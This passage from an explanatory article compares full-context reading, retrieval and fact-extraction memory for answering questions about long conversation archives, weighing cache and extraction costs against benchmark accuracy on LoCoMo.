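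The saving depends on how soon the next question comes, because Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes or, for a higher initial charge, an hour. A user who asks one question a day pays the full price each time. Google also charges for storage. For one of its models, keeping this archive in the cache costs $0.25 an hour until the end of 2026, when the rate doubles.

Retrieval and memory also cost money before the first question. At the embedding price that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit paid, indexing 500,000 tokens of original text costs about one cent. Extracting facts costs more because a language model has to read the text and write the entries. Using the inexpensive GPT-5-nano, they paid $0.04 for each history of about 100,000 tokens and estimate $0.21 for 500,000. When GPT-5-mini answered the questions and the history was read from the cache after the first one, memory became cheaper than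 full reading after about ten questions. If the cache expired between questions, memory would already be cheaper at the second.

GPT-5-nano, the original extractor, processed more than three times as many tokens as the conversations contained, counting its instructions and output. If Claude Fable 5, a stronger extractor, used tokens at the same rate, building a memory of the 500,000-token archive would cost about $33. That would pay off after seven questions compared with uncached reading, or 60 compared with cached reading.

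### Which method suits which task

Reading the full archive is a good fit when the archive fits in the window, the questions need several facts or a summary, and they come close enough together to share a cache. It also avoids the risk that search or extraction leaves something out. It doesn't work for an archive larger than the window, and a weaker model may do better with less text, as Qwen did on LoCoMo.

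Retrieval works best for direct questions about a large or changing collection, especially when the questions are far apart in time. An index takes so little compute to build that it is worthwhile almost immediately. A memory of extracted facts makes more sense when the same user returns for months and the system mostly needs to recall stable preferences or the latest value of something. This memory should keep dates and links to the original messages.

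Combining retrieval with long context can avoid some of these weaknesses. A system can search for relevant documents and then give the model each one in full, so that facts stay with their context. Restoring titles and abstracts around the retrieved paragraphs raised scores for four of the five models that Banerjee and colleagues tested on scientific papers. Hybrid systems can also use retrieval for simple questions and full reading for harder ones, though they have to classify each question before answering it.

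Stronger models have made full reading more competitive with retrieval. In 2025, GPT-4o mini answered LoCoMo's questions about as well from ten messages as from the whole conversation. By March 2026, GPT-5-mini reached 92.9% by reading the whole conversation, close to the highest score possible with LoCoMo's faulty answer key. GPT-6 Astra finds planted passages almost perfectly in up to a million tokens, which suggests that full reading will work well at increasing lengths. Cached reading on Claude Fable 5.2 now costs only two and a half times as much as retrieval in the example above. None of these comparisons tested a frontier model from late 2026 on questions that require combining facts from across a 500,000-token archive.
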